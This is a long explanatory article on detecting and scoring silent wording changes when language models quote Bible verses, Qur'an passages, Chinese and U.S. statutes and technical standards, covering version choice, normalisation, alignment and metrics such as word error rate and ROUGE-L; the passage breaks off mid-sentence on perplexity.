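# Detecting silent paraphrase drift when language models quote scripture, statutes and standards

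## Verbatim quotation and silent alteration

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write by predicting how a passage continues. People often use them to look up authoritative texts, meaning texts whose exact wording matters to those who use them, such as verses of scripture, sections of statutes and clauses of technical standards. A quotation of such a text can look correct even when one word is wrong.

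In late 2024 Kaiser asked eleven models for John 3:16 in the New International Version (NIV), a widely read modern English Bible, and told them to return only the verse. Ten quoted it exactly. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, gave the whole verse but added one word, changing "his one and only Son" to "his one and only begotten Son". The King James Version (KJV) of 1611 has "only begotten Son".

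Nothing on the screen marks the addition. The sentence is grammatical, the word is biblical, and many readers have met it in this verse. To catch it, a reader must know the NIV by heart or open a copy. Bobby Gruenewald, who runs the Bible app YouVersion, said in an interview repeated in Australian Prayer Network's *AI’s Bible Misquotes Range From 15% to 60%* (2026) that people who have not memorised Scripture may not notice a subtle change. Many of them also do not check, and treat a chatbot as a kind of oracle, according to *Verfälscht ChatGPT die Bibel?* (2026), a German report of a later interview. Christianity Today's *YouVersion’s Biggest Problem Is Claude, ChatGPT Misquoting the Bible* (2026) leads with Gruenewald's larger fear, a forecast rather than a finding, that chatbots could undo the work of Bible translators for a generation.

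Quotation errors may seem much less serious in ordinary use. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, calls language models' Bible quotations "stunningly accurate". The worst faults he reports in *How to set up your LLM as a Bible study tutor* are some bad punctuation at the ends of verses and, once, a clause missing from the middle of a verse without an ellipsis. Such impressions leave out any faults the reader didn't notice.

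### What counts as silent drift

An answer shows silent paraphrase drift when it presents its wording as exact but that wording differs from the reference text without any sign of a change. The reference text is the dated edition or version used for comparison.

Quotation marks in general "indicate a verbatim reproduction", according to the official summary of *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.*, a 1991 U.S. Supreme Court libel case about words attributed to a psychoanalyst. The Court refused to protect an altered quotation merely because it was a rational interpretation of what the speaker had said, since quotation marks signal to the reader that the writer is not interpreting. For libel, though, an alteration mattered only if it changed the meaning, whereas a change of wording is enough to count as silent drift.

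When a prompt asks only for the text of a provision, the answer is a quotation, with or without quotation marks. In *CLAW*, a test of how well models know Chinese statutes, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked only for the original text of a numbered provision as of a given date. One of their examples is a clear case of drift. China's Patent Law of 2008 provides that the "procedures, time limits, etc." of a confidentiality review follow the State Council's provisions. The model DeepSeek-R1 reproduced the preceding sentence exactly, but then wrote that the State Council stipulates the "specific measures" of the review, omitting the reference to time limits.

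Academic style guides have settled rules for marking changes to a quotation. Under the American Psychological Association's rules, as summarised by Royal Roads University, a writer may silently change the case of the first letter, some closing punctuation, and single quotation marks to double or the reverse, but must note every other change. Tilburg University's *Allowed changes to direct quotations* gives the ellipsis as the usual way to mark an omission, and using one would have made Sanger's missing clause an honest abridgement.

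Some texts do not allow even these small changes. Gruenewald holds that every word and punctuation mark in a Bible translation carries meaning. The KJV prints "LORD" in capitals where the Hebrew has the personal name of God. An answer that prints "Lord" instead, as one quotation from Lamentations in Kaiser's results does, loses this distinction, and a comparison that ignores capitalization cannot detect the loss. Anyone who counts drift has to decide which differences to ignore for the text in question, and report that decision.

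Several related faults need a different remedy from drift, and a count that mixes them with drift is hard to interpret. An open paraphrase, for example, does not claim to give the exact words, but it can still be false. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a recent Delaware case in which a lawyer corrected the misquotation in a brief by removing the fabricated quotation marks, but left the false legal propositions in place.

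An invented passage has no original to drift from. ChatGPT once produced a verse about a "Mocker of Defamers" and labelled it John 5:5, according to Israel365 News' *YouVersion CEO* (2026). Some cases are harder to classify. When asked for Article 172 of China's Criminal Procedure Law, DeepSeek-R1 gave the article correctly but then added sentences reworked from elsewhere in the same law, one of which sent seized property to the court instead of the state treasury. Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues (2025) used a workable test in *IslamicEval 2025*, a competition to detect misquotations of the Qur'an and of hadith (reports of the Prophet Muhammad's words and deeds). Specialists in Islamic studies decided which verse or hadith each faulty quotation was meant to be and supplied the correct text, or wrote "Wrong" if they could not identify one. By this test, a quotation has drifted if its intended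 source can be identified and is invented if not, which leaves a little room for judgement.

A model can also quote a text exactly but give the wrong reference for it. When Xu and colleagues asked for the third paragraph of Article 25 of the Administrative Litigation Law, DeepSeek-R1 returned the exact words of the fourth. Mubarak and colleagues did not check chapter or hadith numbers, so their figures exclude this kind of error.

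A refusal is at least visible to the reader. DeepSeek-R1 declined to provide a tariff statute from April 2024, citing a knowledge cutoff of July 2024. The cutoff came after the statute, so it didn't justify the refusal, but the answer gave readers no false quotation.

### How a model produces a quotation

A language model has no step in which it opens a book. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given everything written so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The system picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again. A quotation comes out in the same way as a joke or a recipe. The probability of getting a passage of *n* tokens exactly right is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken with the request *c* and the correct tokens before it already in place:

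$P(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid c)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid c,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$

Even a small chance of error at each token makes a long quotation much less likely to be exact than a short one. If a model samples tokens according to their predicted probabilities, and every correct token has a probability of 99.9%, it will reproduce a 30-token verse perfectly 97% of the time and a 1,000-token chapter only 37% of the time.

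Random sampling does not explain every alteration. *Can LLMs Accurately Recall the Bible* (Best of AI, 2024) reports that Kaiser ran the Bible test at temperature 0, where the system picks the most likely token at every step. The model therefore gave "begotten", or its first token, a higher probability than "Son" after "his one and only".

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found more extreme cases in F. Scott Fitzgerald's *The Great Gatsby*. For one passage, the exact continuation had a measured probability of zero, while the versions within five edits of it had a combined probability of 0.82. Of that, 0.78 came from a single version that differed from the original only in lacking the full stop after "That was it". A model can evidently memorize a text almost completely but with a mistake in it, and repeating the request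 will usually produce the same mistake.

All of this concerns recitation from memory, where the text is not in the model's input and the model has to produce it from its parameters, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour. Copying from input is a different task, because the text is already there in the user's message or an attached document. *GRACE* (2026) compared two models on questions of Canadian law, with and without the statute supplied, and searched the source for every quotation. When the statute was withheld, both models gave substantially more quotations that could not be found in the source.

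Models do not always copy a text exactly, even when it is in the input. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) used models to extract parents' own words from interview transcripts. The instruction did not insist on exact wording, and DeepSeek-V3.2 copied the words verbatim 95% of the time, while GPT-5.4 did so less than half the time. Models can also still draw on memory when they are given a text. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) treats memory and context as competing sources, and measured across 31 models how much simply rephrasing the question changed the share of answers that came from memory.

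A retrieval system searches for a source and places its text in the model's input, so the model can copy the passage instead of reciting it from memory. This helps only if the search finds the right text, because even an exact copy of an outdated provision gives the wrong law. Xu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1's search function to ask for Article 82 of China's Securities Law as it stood on 31 August 2014. The model answered with a long provision on company takeovers, taken from a web page dated 1998. A 2005 revision had renumbered that provision as Article 89, and Article 82 was by then a single sentence banning the use of misappropriated public funds to trade securities.

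YouVersion's search tool uses AI to find suitable verses and then displays the stored Bible text, so no model has to write the verses out.

### Several texts under one name

The Securities Law example points to a difficulty in defining drift. Drift is a departure from a reference text, but most authoritative texts have several versions that could serve as the reference.

Whether a quotation is exact depends on which version it is checked against. The Bible has dozens of English translations, and some have more than one edition. The 2011 NIV, for example, differs in places from the 1984 NIV. A request for "John 3:16" with no translation named therefore has many correct answers. Statutes change by amendment. Xu and colleagues collected all 306 Chinese national statutes and found 424 versions, which is why their questions include a date. Even with a date, the reference text can be wrong. One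 question is about Article 11 of the Administrative Litigation Law on 27 June 2017, four days before a revision took effect. According to the paper's own commentary, the text it gives as the right answer was Article 12 in the version then in force. Technical standards usually have the year in their designation. ISO 9001:2008 and ISO 9001:2015 are different editions of the same quality management standard, so a quotation from "ISO 9001" could be exact in one and wrong in the other.

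When models quote the Qur'an, the problem arises even in spelling. Its traditional orthography, the Uthmani script, differs from modern Arabic spelling, and diacritics, the small marks that show short vowels, may be present in full, in part or not at all. Mubarak and colleagues took the Uthmani script as their standard, accepting missing diacritics but counting wrong ones as errors. Readers supply missing vowels anyway, but a wrong vowel can turn the word into a different one. The group also counted any incomplete verse as an error, which is stricter than the definition of drift needs to be. Accurately quoting half a verse in the middle of a sentence is normal practice, but it is a silent omission when someone has asked for the whole verse.

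A mismatch with one edition proves little until someone checks the quotation against the others. If the words match another edition exactly, the answer has the wrong label, but if they match none, they have drifted. Llama's John 3:16 combines wording from the NIV and the KJV and matches neither.

### Terms from the study of manuscripts

Textual criticism is the study of how texts changed as people copied them by hand. Its usual aim is to recover an earlier wording. Its basic terms apply fairly easily to language models. A witness is any copy of a text that scholars compare with others, such as a manuscript, a printed edition or, here, a model's output. A variant is one place where a copy differs from the reference text or from another copy. Collation means lining up several witnesses and recording every variant.

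Kaiser's results for another verse, Obadiah 1:16 in the NIV, make a small collation. Three of the eleven models had the verse right. Llama 3.3 70B gave the preceding verse instead, with a "For" added at the start, and Llama 3.1 8B returned something unrecognisable. The other six answers, at three places in the verse, look like this:

| Witness | Opening | Place | Later phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIV (reference text) | Just as you drank | holy hill | drink and drink |
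| Llama 3.1 70B | Just as you have drunk | holy hill | drink and drink |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | As you have drunk | holy hill | drink and drink |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | As you have drunk | holy hill | drink and drink |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | As you have drunk | holy mountain | drink and drink |
| GPT-4o mini | For as you have drunk | holy hill | drink and swallow |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | For as you have drunk | holy mountain | drink and swallow |

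All six models have "have drunk" for "drank". Textual critics pay attention to agreements like this one, because copies that share an unlikely error have often inherited it from a common ancestor. They use many such agreements to draw a stemma, a diagram of which copies descend from which. The KJV is an obvious possible source here, since it has "ye have drunk", "mountain" and "swallow" in this verse. But other translations have more or less the same wording, and the six models could have picked up the phrase separately.

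Textual critics have faced this kind of uncertainty for centuries. Because the originals of most ancient works are lost, they have had to infer from the copies alone what changed and how. People who study a language model's quotations can usually look up the reference text and see what changed. They often still have to infer how the change arose, because companies seldom publish their training data and a misquoted verse doesn't show where an added word came from.

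## Comparing a quotation with its source

Comparing a model's quotation with its source takes six steps. The checker, either a person or a program, finds the quotation in the answer, decides which version it should match, normalises both texts, aligns them word by word, records the variants and calculates a score. Choosing the wrong version in the second step can affect the score more than any mistake the model made.

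### Preparing the two texts

The quotation is easy to find when the prompt asked for nothing else, but the answer may still contain stray text. One of DeepSeek-R1's answers in the appendix to Xu and colleagues' paper opens with the word "markdown", apparently left over from formatting. In a longer answer, the checker has to look for quotation marks, indented blocks and references such as "Psalm 23:1", and note any version named in the answer.

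If the prompt names a version, that version is the reference text. If only the answer names one, the quotation should match that version. If neither names a version, the checker can compare the quotation with every plausible version and use the closest one, but should report this, because adding versions to the search can only lower the number of errors found.

Version names are often too vague to identify the exact text. According to The NIV Bible, the translation's own website, about 95% of the 2011 text matches the 1984 text, based on the number of word changes. A perfect quotation of the 1984 edition would therefore seem to have roughly one word in twenty wrong when checked against the 2011 edition. Statutes have the same problem. When Xu and colleagues asked Doubao-1.5-Pro for Article 11 of China's Administrative Litigation Law as it stood in June 2017, it gave the version from the original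 1989 law. A checker with only the 2017 text could easily mistake that answer for a fabrication.

A perfect match does not always show which version the model was quoting. Bible Gateway's *Psalm 23:1* lists the verse in many English translations, and several are worded identically.

Normalisation removes differences that the checker is set to ignore. For English text, this usually means treating curly and straight quotation marks as the same, collapsing extra spaces, and deleting verse numbers and footnote markers. Many checkers also ignore capitals and punctuation. Each of these steps hides some differences between the quotation and its source, so the raw text is worth keeping as well.

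The reference text itself can need a lot of this work, as BibleServer's *Psalm 23* shows. Its NIV text has a footnote marker, "[1]", in the middle of verse 4. It ends the psalm with "for ever", where American printings of the NIV have "forever", and a program that splits text at spaces will count that one space as two errors. Its King James text has "for his name' sake" in verse 3, where other copies have "name's sake". Removing the apostrophes doesn't fix this mismatch, because it leaves "name" in one text and "names" in the other.

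### Aligning the words

Alignment pairs up the words of the two texts so as to need as few changes as possible. The smallest possible number of changes is the edit distance. Let the reference text have the words $r_1,\dots,r_m$ and the quotation the words $q_1,\dots,q_n$, and let $d(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ words of the reference text and the first $j$ words of the quotation. Then $d(i,0)=i$, since all $i$ words are missing, and $d(0,j)=j$, since all $j$ words are extra. Every other value follows from its neighbours:

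$d(i,j)=\min\{\,d(i-1,j)+1,\;\; d(i,j-1)+1,\;\; d(i-1,j-1)+[r_i\neq q_j]\,\}$

The options inside the braces are a missing word, an added word, and a pair of aligned words. The square bracket is 0 if the two words are the same and 1 if they differ. A program fills in a table of these values, takes the edit distance from the last cell, $d(m,n)$, and traces its choices backwards to recover the alignment.

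In this version, every word of the reference text that the quotation leaves out increases the distance, which is right if someone asked for the whole verse. Where half a verse is a fair quotation, the checker can set $d(i,0)=0$ for every $i$ and take the smallest value of $d(i,n)$. Omitted words then increase the distance only if they fall within the quoted stretch.

The alignment gives the checker a list of variants, each with its place and the wording in both the reference text and the quotation. A person should review this list before counting anything, because two neighbouring words in the wrong order appear as two changes, though most readers would call that one mistake. Several alignments also often tie for the fewest changes, and the program chooses between them arbitrarily.

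### Three scores

Exact match asks only whether anything differs. If $\nu$ stands for the chosen normalisation, the score for $N$ quotations $q^{(k)}$ with reference texts $r^{(k)}$ is the share that come out identical:

$\text{EM}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left[\nu(q^{(k)})=\nu(r^{(k)})\right]$

Here the bracket is 1 if the two are equal and 0 otherwise. This score is the closest to the definition of silent drift. It treats a single wrong word the same as a page of invented text, and it penalizes long passages more.

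Word error rate (WER) measures how much differs. It is the number of substituted words $S$, missing words $D$ and added words $I$ in the alignment, divided by the length of the reference text:

$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{m}$

The error rate can exceed 1. When asked for Article 63 of China's Road Traffic Safety Law, which covers what pedestrians may not do, DeepSeek-R1 gave the article perfectly but put all of Article 62 before it. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a checker would normally count characters rather than words. Article 62 is more than twice as long as Article 63, so the error rate is above 2 even though every character of Article 63 is present and in order.

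The average error rate depends on how it is calculated. If a model makes two errors in a nine-word verse and none in a 100-word one, the mean of the two rates is 0.11, but the pooled rate (total errors divided by total words) is 0.02. Either is defensible, as long as the checker reports which one it uses.

ROUGE-L comes from the evaluation of automatic summaries. It rests on the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appear in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. If that series has $L$ words, recall is the share of the reference text it covers, precision is the share of the quotation it covers, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

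$R=\frac{L}{m},\qquad P=\frac{L}{n},\qquad \text{F1}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2L}{m+n}$

Papers use the name "ROUGE-L" for several different calculations. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015), which set up a scoring system for image captions, uses a weighted formula that favours recall:

$\text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{(1+\beta^2)RP}{R+\beta^2P},\qquad \beta=1.2$

*Epistemic-aware Vision-Language Foundation Model for Fetal Ultrasound Interpretation* (2025) defines ROUGE-L as recall alone, so added words don't lower the score, and DeepSeek-R1's double article would score a perfect 1. *DPS* (2025), on summarising software code, uses F1 but applies a "stemmer", which strips word endings before comparing. This is sensible for summaries, but in a quotation it would hide a change from "respecting" to "respected". Readers therefore need to know the formula and settings to interpret a ROUGE-L score for quotations.

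### One psalm, several reference texts

Suppose a model quotes the opening of Psalm 23 as "The LORD is my shepherd; I shall not be in want". Most English readers know the verse from the King James Version, which BibleServer gives as "The LORD is my shepherd; I shall not want". Aligning the two shows that the quotation keeps all nine words of the King James verse in order and adds "be" and "in" between "not" and "want". Dividing the two added words by the nine in the source gives a word error rate of 0.22.

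The two extra words, however, come from the NIV, which had "The Lord is my shepherd, I shall not be in want" until 2011, as Logos' *The World's Most Popular Bible* recounts. According to the article, the phrase was hardly natural English but kept the rhythm of the King James. The 2011 edition has "I lack nothing", which had already appeared in Today's New International Version, a revision that never caught on. The Christian Century's *Bible verses compared* (2005) confirms that the wording in Today's New International Version differs from that of the early 1980s NIV.

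With capitals and punctuation ignored, the same quotation scores as follows:

| Reference text | Words | Changes | WER | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King James Version | 9 | 2 added | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| King James Version, with heading | 13 | 4 missing, 2 added | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| NIV, 1984 | 11 | none | 0 | 1.00 |
| NIV, 2011 | 8 | 2 substituted, 3 added | 0.63 | 0.63 |

BibleServer's King James text counts the heading, "A Psalm of David", as part of verse 1, though many printed Bibles set it apart. A program that used BibleServer's text as its reference without checking it would double the error rate for a quotation that left out those four words.

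The correct result depends on which version the user requested. If the user asked for the King James Version, the quotation is wrong and the 0.22 remains valid, although the match with the 1984 NIV explains where the words probably came from. If the user asked for the "NIV", a fair checker would report an exact match with the superseded 1984 edition. Anyone who checked only the 2011 text would record five errors in an eight-word verse and might conclude that the model could not quote the Bible.

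Even the 1984 NIV matches the quotation only if we ignore punctuation. It has a comma after "shepherd", while the quotation has a semicolon, as in the King James. If punctuation matters, as Gruenewald holds, the quotation is a blend that matches neither Bible, much like Llama's quotation of John 3:16.

The choice of formula also affects the score, but less. Compared with the King James verse without its heading, the quotation scores 0.90 on ROUGE-L F1, 0.92 on the captioning formula and 1.00 on recall alone.

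### A missing "no"

The first ten words of the First Amendment to the U.S. Constitution, in the text published by the University of Chicago Press, are "Congress shall make no law respecting an establishment of religion". A misquotation that drops "no" turns the prohibition into a command to legislate, but one that replaces "respecting" with "regarding" leaves the meaning largely unchanged, though a lawyer might still object to it.

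Word error rate does not separate them. Each has one change in ten words, so each scores 0.10.

ROUGE-L F1 gives the two misquotations different scores, but the one that reverses the law scores higher. When "no" is missing, the quotation has nine words, all of which match the ten-word source, so the score is 2 × 9 / (10 + 9), or about 0.95. When "regarding" replaces "respecting", nine words still match, but the quotation has ten, so the score is 2 × 9 / (10 + 10), or 0.90.

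This follows from how the score is calculated and would happen with any words. Omitting a word lowers recall but leaves precision perfect, while replacing it lowers both, because a replacement counts as one word missing and another added. ROUGE-L F1 is therefore always higher when a word is dropped than when it is replaced with a different one. The captioning formula narrows the gap, to 0.94 against 0.90, but the omission still scores higher. Recall alone is 0.90 for both misquotations.

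### Why similarity of meaning is the wrong test

Another way to compare a quotation with its source is to measure similarity in meaning instead of wording. The usual tools rely on embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to words or sentences so that those used in similar ways get similar numbers. BERTScore, one of the best known, pairs each token of the source with the most similar token of the quotation and averages the similarities. It then does the same in the other direction and combines the two averages into an F1 score.

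Scores based on meaning, such as BERTScore, are designed to tolerate paraphrase. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) illustrates why this is useful with the sentence "The cat sat on a mat". It argues that scores based on wording typically rate "The mat sat on a cat" above "My cat sat on a rug", although the second is much closer in meaning. This is true of scores that count characters, or shared words in any order, but the two sentences tie on word error rate and ROUGE-L. Tolerating paraphrase is sensible for the paper's task, which is checking whether a program has extracted the right claim from an article. But both sentences are wrong as exact quotations, so a score that rates either one highly is unsuitable for checking them. When Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4o on Chinese statutes, for instance, it scored 0.592 on BERTScore but 0.018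 on BLEU, which counts shared runs of words.

Embeddings also do badly on the changes of meaning that matter most. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) observes that semantic similarity is usually defined mainly by topic, without regard to negation. A law that forbids something and a law that permits it have the same topic. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026), on reconstructing language from brain recordings, warns that embedding similarity scores can penalise a flipped negation or dropped content too lightly. It also found that fixed outputs that ignored the brain signal still earned comparatively high similarity scores, although their word error rate was close to the maximum.

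BERTScore would probably score the First Amendment misquotation that drops "no" below the one that changes "respecting" to "regarding", because "regarding" closely matches the word it replaces and the missing "no" has no match. But both would score close to 1, like the correct text, and a threshold loose enough to accept "regarding" may also accept the missing "no". A language model acting as judge, which the paper on Czech and Slovak uses to get around the negation problem, might well notice the missing "no". But ordinary code can check perfectly whether two strings are the same, so using a model for that check only adds a source of error.

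A more modest repair keeps the word-by-word alignment and makes some words cost more than others. Good candidates are:

- negations, such as "no", "not" and "never"
- modal verbs, such as "shall", "may" and "should" (in ISO standards "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation)
- numbers, including dates and time limits
- words that open an exception, such as "unless", "except" and "only"

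Each change then gets the weight of the heaviest word involved, and the sum of these weights is divided by the total weight of the reference text. If "shall" and "no" weigh 5 and every other word weighs 1, the First Amendment clause has a total weight of 18. Dropping "no" scores 5/18, or 0.28, while replacing "respecting" with "regarding" scores 1/18, or 0.06, so the more serious error now scores much higher.

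The weight of 5 is arbitrary, and anyone who wanted to rely on it would have to test it against the judgement of lawyers or scholars. The list of words is also crude. It would flag a change from "I lack nothing" to "I shall not be in want", which affects a negation and a modal verb but keeps the meaning, and it would miss DeepSeek-R1's omission of "time limits" from the Patent Law. The weights can help a reviewer decide which variants to read first, but they can't show that the rest are harmless, so they belong alongside the plain error rate.

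### A validator for Qur'an recitation

*A Corpus-Aligned Uthmani-to-Standard Quranic Word Mapping and a Deterministic Recitation Validator* (Elnawasany, 2026) describes a program that carries out nearly all of these steps for the Qur'an. The program is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same result, and it uses no language model. Elnawasany built it for people reciting aloud. Speech recognition software turns the recitation into text, and the program then finds the verse and lists the mistakes.

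Most of the difficulty is in normalisation. The traditional Uthmani script often writes a long "a" as a small alef above the line, which is a single Unicode character. Modern spelling has a full letter there in some words and nothing in others, so no single rule works. Functions in two common Arabic software toolkits delete the small alef, which gives the correct modern spelling for only 359 of the 2,290 word forms Elnawasany tested. The validator looks these words up in a table instead.

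The table lookup is the second of seven steps. The program first puts the characters into a standard Unicode form. After the lookup, it strips vowel signs and recitation marks, handles any small alef not in the table according to the letter before it, merges the different spellings of alef and of hamza (the glottal stop), and applies further spelling rules. Finally, it deletes surplus spaces and anything that isn't Arabic.

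Elnawasany tested the procedure by running the whole Qur'an through it in both scripts. Of 6,236 verses, 5,669 (90.9%) came out identical. The other 567 had spelling differences that the rules do not yet cover. So even if a model quoted every verse flawlessly in modern spelling, an exact-match check against the Uthmani text would still mark about one verse in eleven as wrong after this normalisation.

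To find the verse, the validator searches in four layers and stops as soon as one of them returns something:

1. It looks for verses that contain every word of the input. Elnawasany calls this layer "exact", but it ignores word order and whatever else is in the verse.
2. For words that did not match, it tries their dictionary forms and Arabic roots.
3. It accepts a verse that contains at least 60% of the input words, provided there are three or more of them.
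4. It compares characters and accepts a similarity of 0.45 or higher.

Inputs of more than eight words go to a separate routine that can match several consecutive verses. Once the validator has a verse, it aligns the words and sorts the result by word error rate. Zero is perfect, up to 0.10 is a minor error, up to 0.30 brings a list of corrections, and up to 0.60 flags the verse for review. Above that, the program treats the verse as a wrong match and returns no answer. Those bands suit a student learning to recite, but they would count the First Amendment without its "no", which has an error rate of exactly 0.10, as a minor error.

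The validator passed 122 of its 124 test cases, or 98.4%. Elnawasany wrote both the program and the tests, set no separate cases aside, and states that the figure shows how well the validator handles problems its author had thought of. *Muslim* (Elnawasany, 2026), a companion paper on the voice assistant that uses the validator, explains why an earlier test had given 99.2%. An optional software package was missing, so the fourth layer silently returned nothing and the program ran with only three layers.

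Both failures occur because the altered wording also matches words in another verse, a problem that bears directly on misquotation by language models. Chapter 112 opens *qul huwa llahu ahad*, "Say: He is God, the One". One test replaces *ahad* with *wahid*, another word for "one", and gives the validator only *wahid*. Verse 6:19 contains that word, so the first layer accepts it and the search stops. The other test gives the validator all four verses of the chapter, fifteen words, with the same substitution in the first verse. All four opening words, *qul huwa llahu wahid*, occur somewhere in 6:19, so the validator starts from that verse and cannot fit the rest of the recitation to it. It then reports the whole chapter as verse 112:4 with ten added words.

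Because of one wrong word, the quotation matched the wrong verse perfectly and the right verse only nearly. Elnawasany proposes scoring the candidates against each other instead of accepting the first match, but has not yet built this. For the longer test, plain word error rate would already help, because *Qul huwa llahu wahid* differs by only one word from the four words of 112:1 but lacks most of 6:19, which is a long verse.

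Sometimes no scoring method can identify the verse, because the words fit more than one. Elnawasany counted 1,030 verses, 16.5% of the Qur'an, that share their first four words, after normalisation, with at least one other verse. The most common opening, "O you who believe", begins 88 verses in 20 chapters. A reciter can be asked to continue, but a checker with a four-word quotation in a finished answer has to list all the candidates, or rely on the chapter and verse number if the model gave one.

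A model is easier to check than a reciter mainly because the checker has the verse number. If someone asks a chatbot for Qur'an 112:1, the checker can skip the search, compare the answer with that verse, and find the single substitution of *wahid* for *ahad*. If the answer cites a different verse from the one requested, the checker can compare the words with both.

The normalisation would need to change, however. The validator strips all vowel signs before comparing texts, which makes sense for judging a reciter because speech recognition transcribes short vowels unreliably. But a language model writes its vowel signs itself, and a wrong one is an error by Mubarak and colleagues' standard. With the current normalisation, a model could get every short vowel in a verse wrong and still receive a perfect score.

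## Scripture quoted from memory

The strict rule on vowel signs comes from IslamicEval 2025, which also produced a detailed count of misquoted scripture. Mubarak and colleagues asked six models 251 questions in Arabic about Islamic law, the interpretation of the Qur'an and other teachings. They told each model to cite evidence from the Qur'an and hadith but did not specify which passages. Specialists in Islamic studies then highlighted everything a model presented as a verse or hadith and marked it correct or incorrect.

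| Model | Qur'an quotations | Correct | Hadith quotations | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 1,104 | 84.06% | 654 | 59.33% |
| Gemma-2-9B, fine-tuned, with retrieval | 1,634 | 82.01% | 467 | 63.17% |
| Gemma-2-9B, fine-tuned | 548 | 65.33% | 372 | 38.17% |
| Jais-13B | 151 | 41.72% | 83 | 26.51% |
| Qwen3-8B | 379 | 6.86% | 55 | 1.82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 797 | 4.77% | 564 | 0.53% |

The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, so all six are small. ALLaM, from Saudi Arabia, and Jais, from Abu Dhabi, are Arabic-focused models. Gemma, Qwen and Llama are general models from Google, Alibaba and Meta, though the team behind Fanar, an Arabic model from Qatar, gave this Gemma extra training.

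Model size does not explain the differences in accuracy. ALLaM is the smallest of the six models and did best on the Qur'an. Llama is slightly larger, yet it got only 38 of its 797 Qur'an quotations and 3 of its 564 hadiths right, despite quoting more hadiths than any other model except ALLaM. Even ALLaM gave about 440 faulty quotations in 251 answers, nearly two per answer.

The best hadith score came from a version of Gemma with a retrieval system that supplied it with passages, so it doesn't measure memory. The best score from memory alone is ALLaM's 59.33%.

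### Why hadith is harder

Every model did worse on hadith than on the Qur'an. Mubarak and colleagues attribute this to the texts themselves, because the Qur'an is fairly short and has a standard wording, while the hadith collections are far larger and vary more. The same saying can reach different collections through different narrators, in slightly different words. One abridgement of Sahih al-Bukhari, among the most respected collections, repeats some hadiths because the later version adds something useful. A model trained on several versions may produce a mixture that matches none of them.

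The marking was also strict. A single error made the whole quotation incorrect, and a run of consecutive verses counted as one quotation, so an error in the third verse made the first two count as incorrect too. The rule against incomplete quotations probably lowered scores most for the longer hadiths. The specialists checked hadiths against six authoritative collections, so they may have marked a genuine wording from another collection as incorrect.

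Wrong vowel signs counted as errors but missing ones did not, so a model that left them out had an advantage. The published rates count wrong vowels and wrong words together, so some of the difference between models may come from how many vowel signs each one writes. Only one specialist marked each answer, which Mubarak and colleagues acknowledge may have introduced mistakes.

Many of the errors were inventions rather than drift. In one part of the competition, entrants had to supply the correct text for each faulty quotation or declare that none existed. An entrant who declared every time that none existed would have scored 67.52%. This means that the specialists had found no intended source for about two-thirds of these quotations, and the remaining third were drift.

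A second set of figures for the Qur'an looks much worse for small models. At the International Islamic University Malaysia, Alghifari, Kartiwi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations in Quranic Content*, measured how often various models generated a verse exactly. The rate was below 1% for most of the small open models and reached 69% for the best commercial one. (Small models that looked verses up in a database exceeded 95% accuracy, in what the paper calls a preliminary result.)

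ALLaM is also a small open model, and 84.06% is far above 1%. The choice of verses may explain part of the gap. Mubarak and colleagues let the models pick their own evidence, and the models probably quoted verses that are common in their training data. Tests of verse generation normally have to specify the verse, so they include rarely quoted ones. Vowel signs could also matter, because exact match against a fully vowelled text fails every quotation that omits them, unless the checker first strips them from both texts.

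### Famous and obscure Bible passages

The most informative public test of Bible quotation dates from December 2024, when Kaiser tested eleven models that newer ones have since replaced. Five of the six prompts asked for a passage word for word, and an answer passed only if it matched the expected text.

| Passage | Translation | Models that passed, of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| John 3:16 | NIV | 10 |
| Romans 6 (whole chapter) | KJV | 10 |
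| Lamentations 3:19–24 | KJV | 8 |
| 2 Chronicles 11:14 | KJV | 7 |
| Obadiah 1:16 | NIV | 3 |

For the 2 Chronicles prompt, Kaiser gave the models a verse and asked for the next one. The sixth prompt described a verse and asked only where to find it, and every model answered correctly.

Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet quoted all five passages correctly. The other eight all failed on Obadiah. According to Best of AI, Kaiser concluded that larger models were more reliable for exact wording, that medium-sized ones sometimes paraphrased or combined translations, and that anyone who needs the precise text should still open a Bible.

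Kaiser asked models for John 3:16, perhaps the most quoted verse in the Bible, and for a verse from Obadiah, one of its least read books, using the same translation and instructions. Ten answers were correct for John 3:16 and three for Obadiah. This is only one pair of verses, but the result fits the idea that models are best at quoting text that appears most often in their training data. Length mattered less than one might expect, since ten of the eleven models reproduced all of Romans 6, which is about 480 words long.

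Llama 3.1 8B gave the only failing answer on Romans 6, and it was nearly correct. The model changed "through Jesus Christ our Lord" to "in Christ Jesus our Lord", replaced "obey it in the lusts thereof" with "obey the same", and added a second "What then?". These three errors amount to nine word changes, a word error rate of about 0.02. On Obadiah, the same model returned a sentence about the destruction of a city called Tahpanhes. Exact match scores both answers as zero.

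A better test of fame would need many passages and a measure of how familiar each one is. *Benchmarking Generative AI on Quranic Knowledge* has a suitable design, although its tasks are answering questions about verses and identifying them. It sorts 200 verses into four tiers of familiarity by their perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a model finds a text. For a passage of *n* tokens to which the model gives probability *P*, the perplexity is

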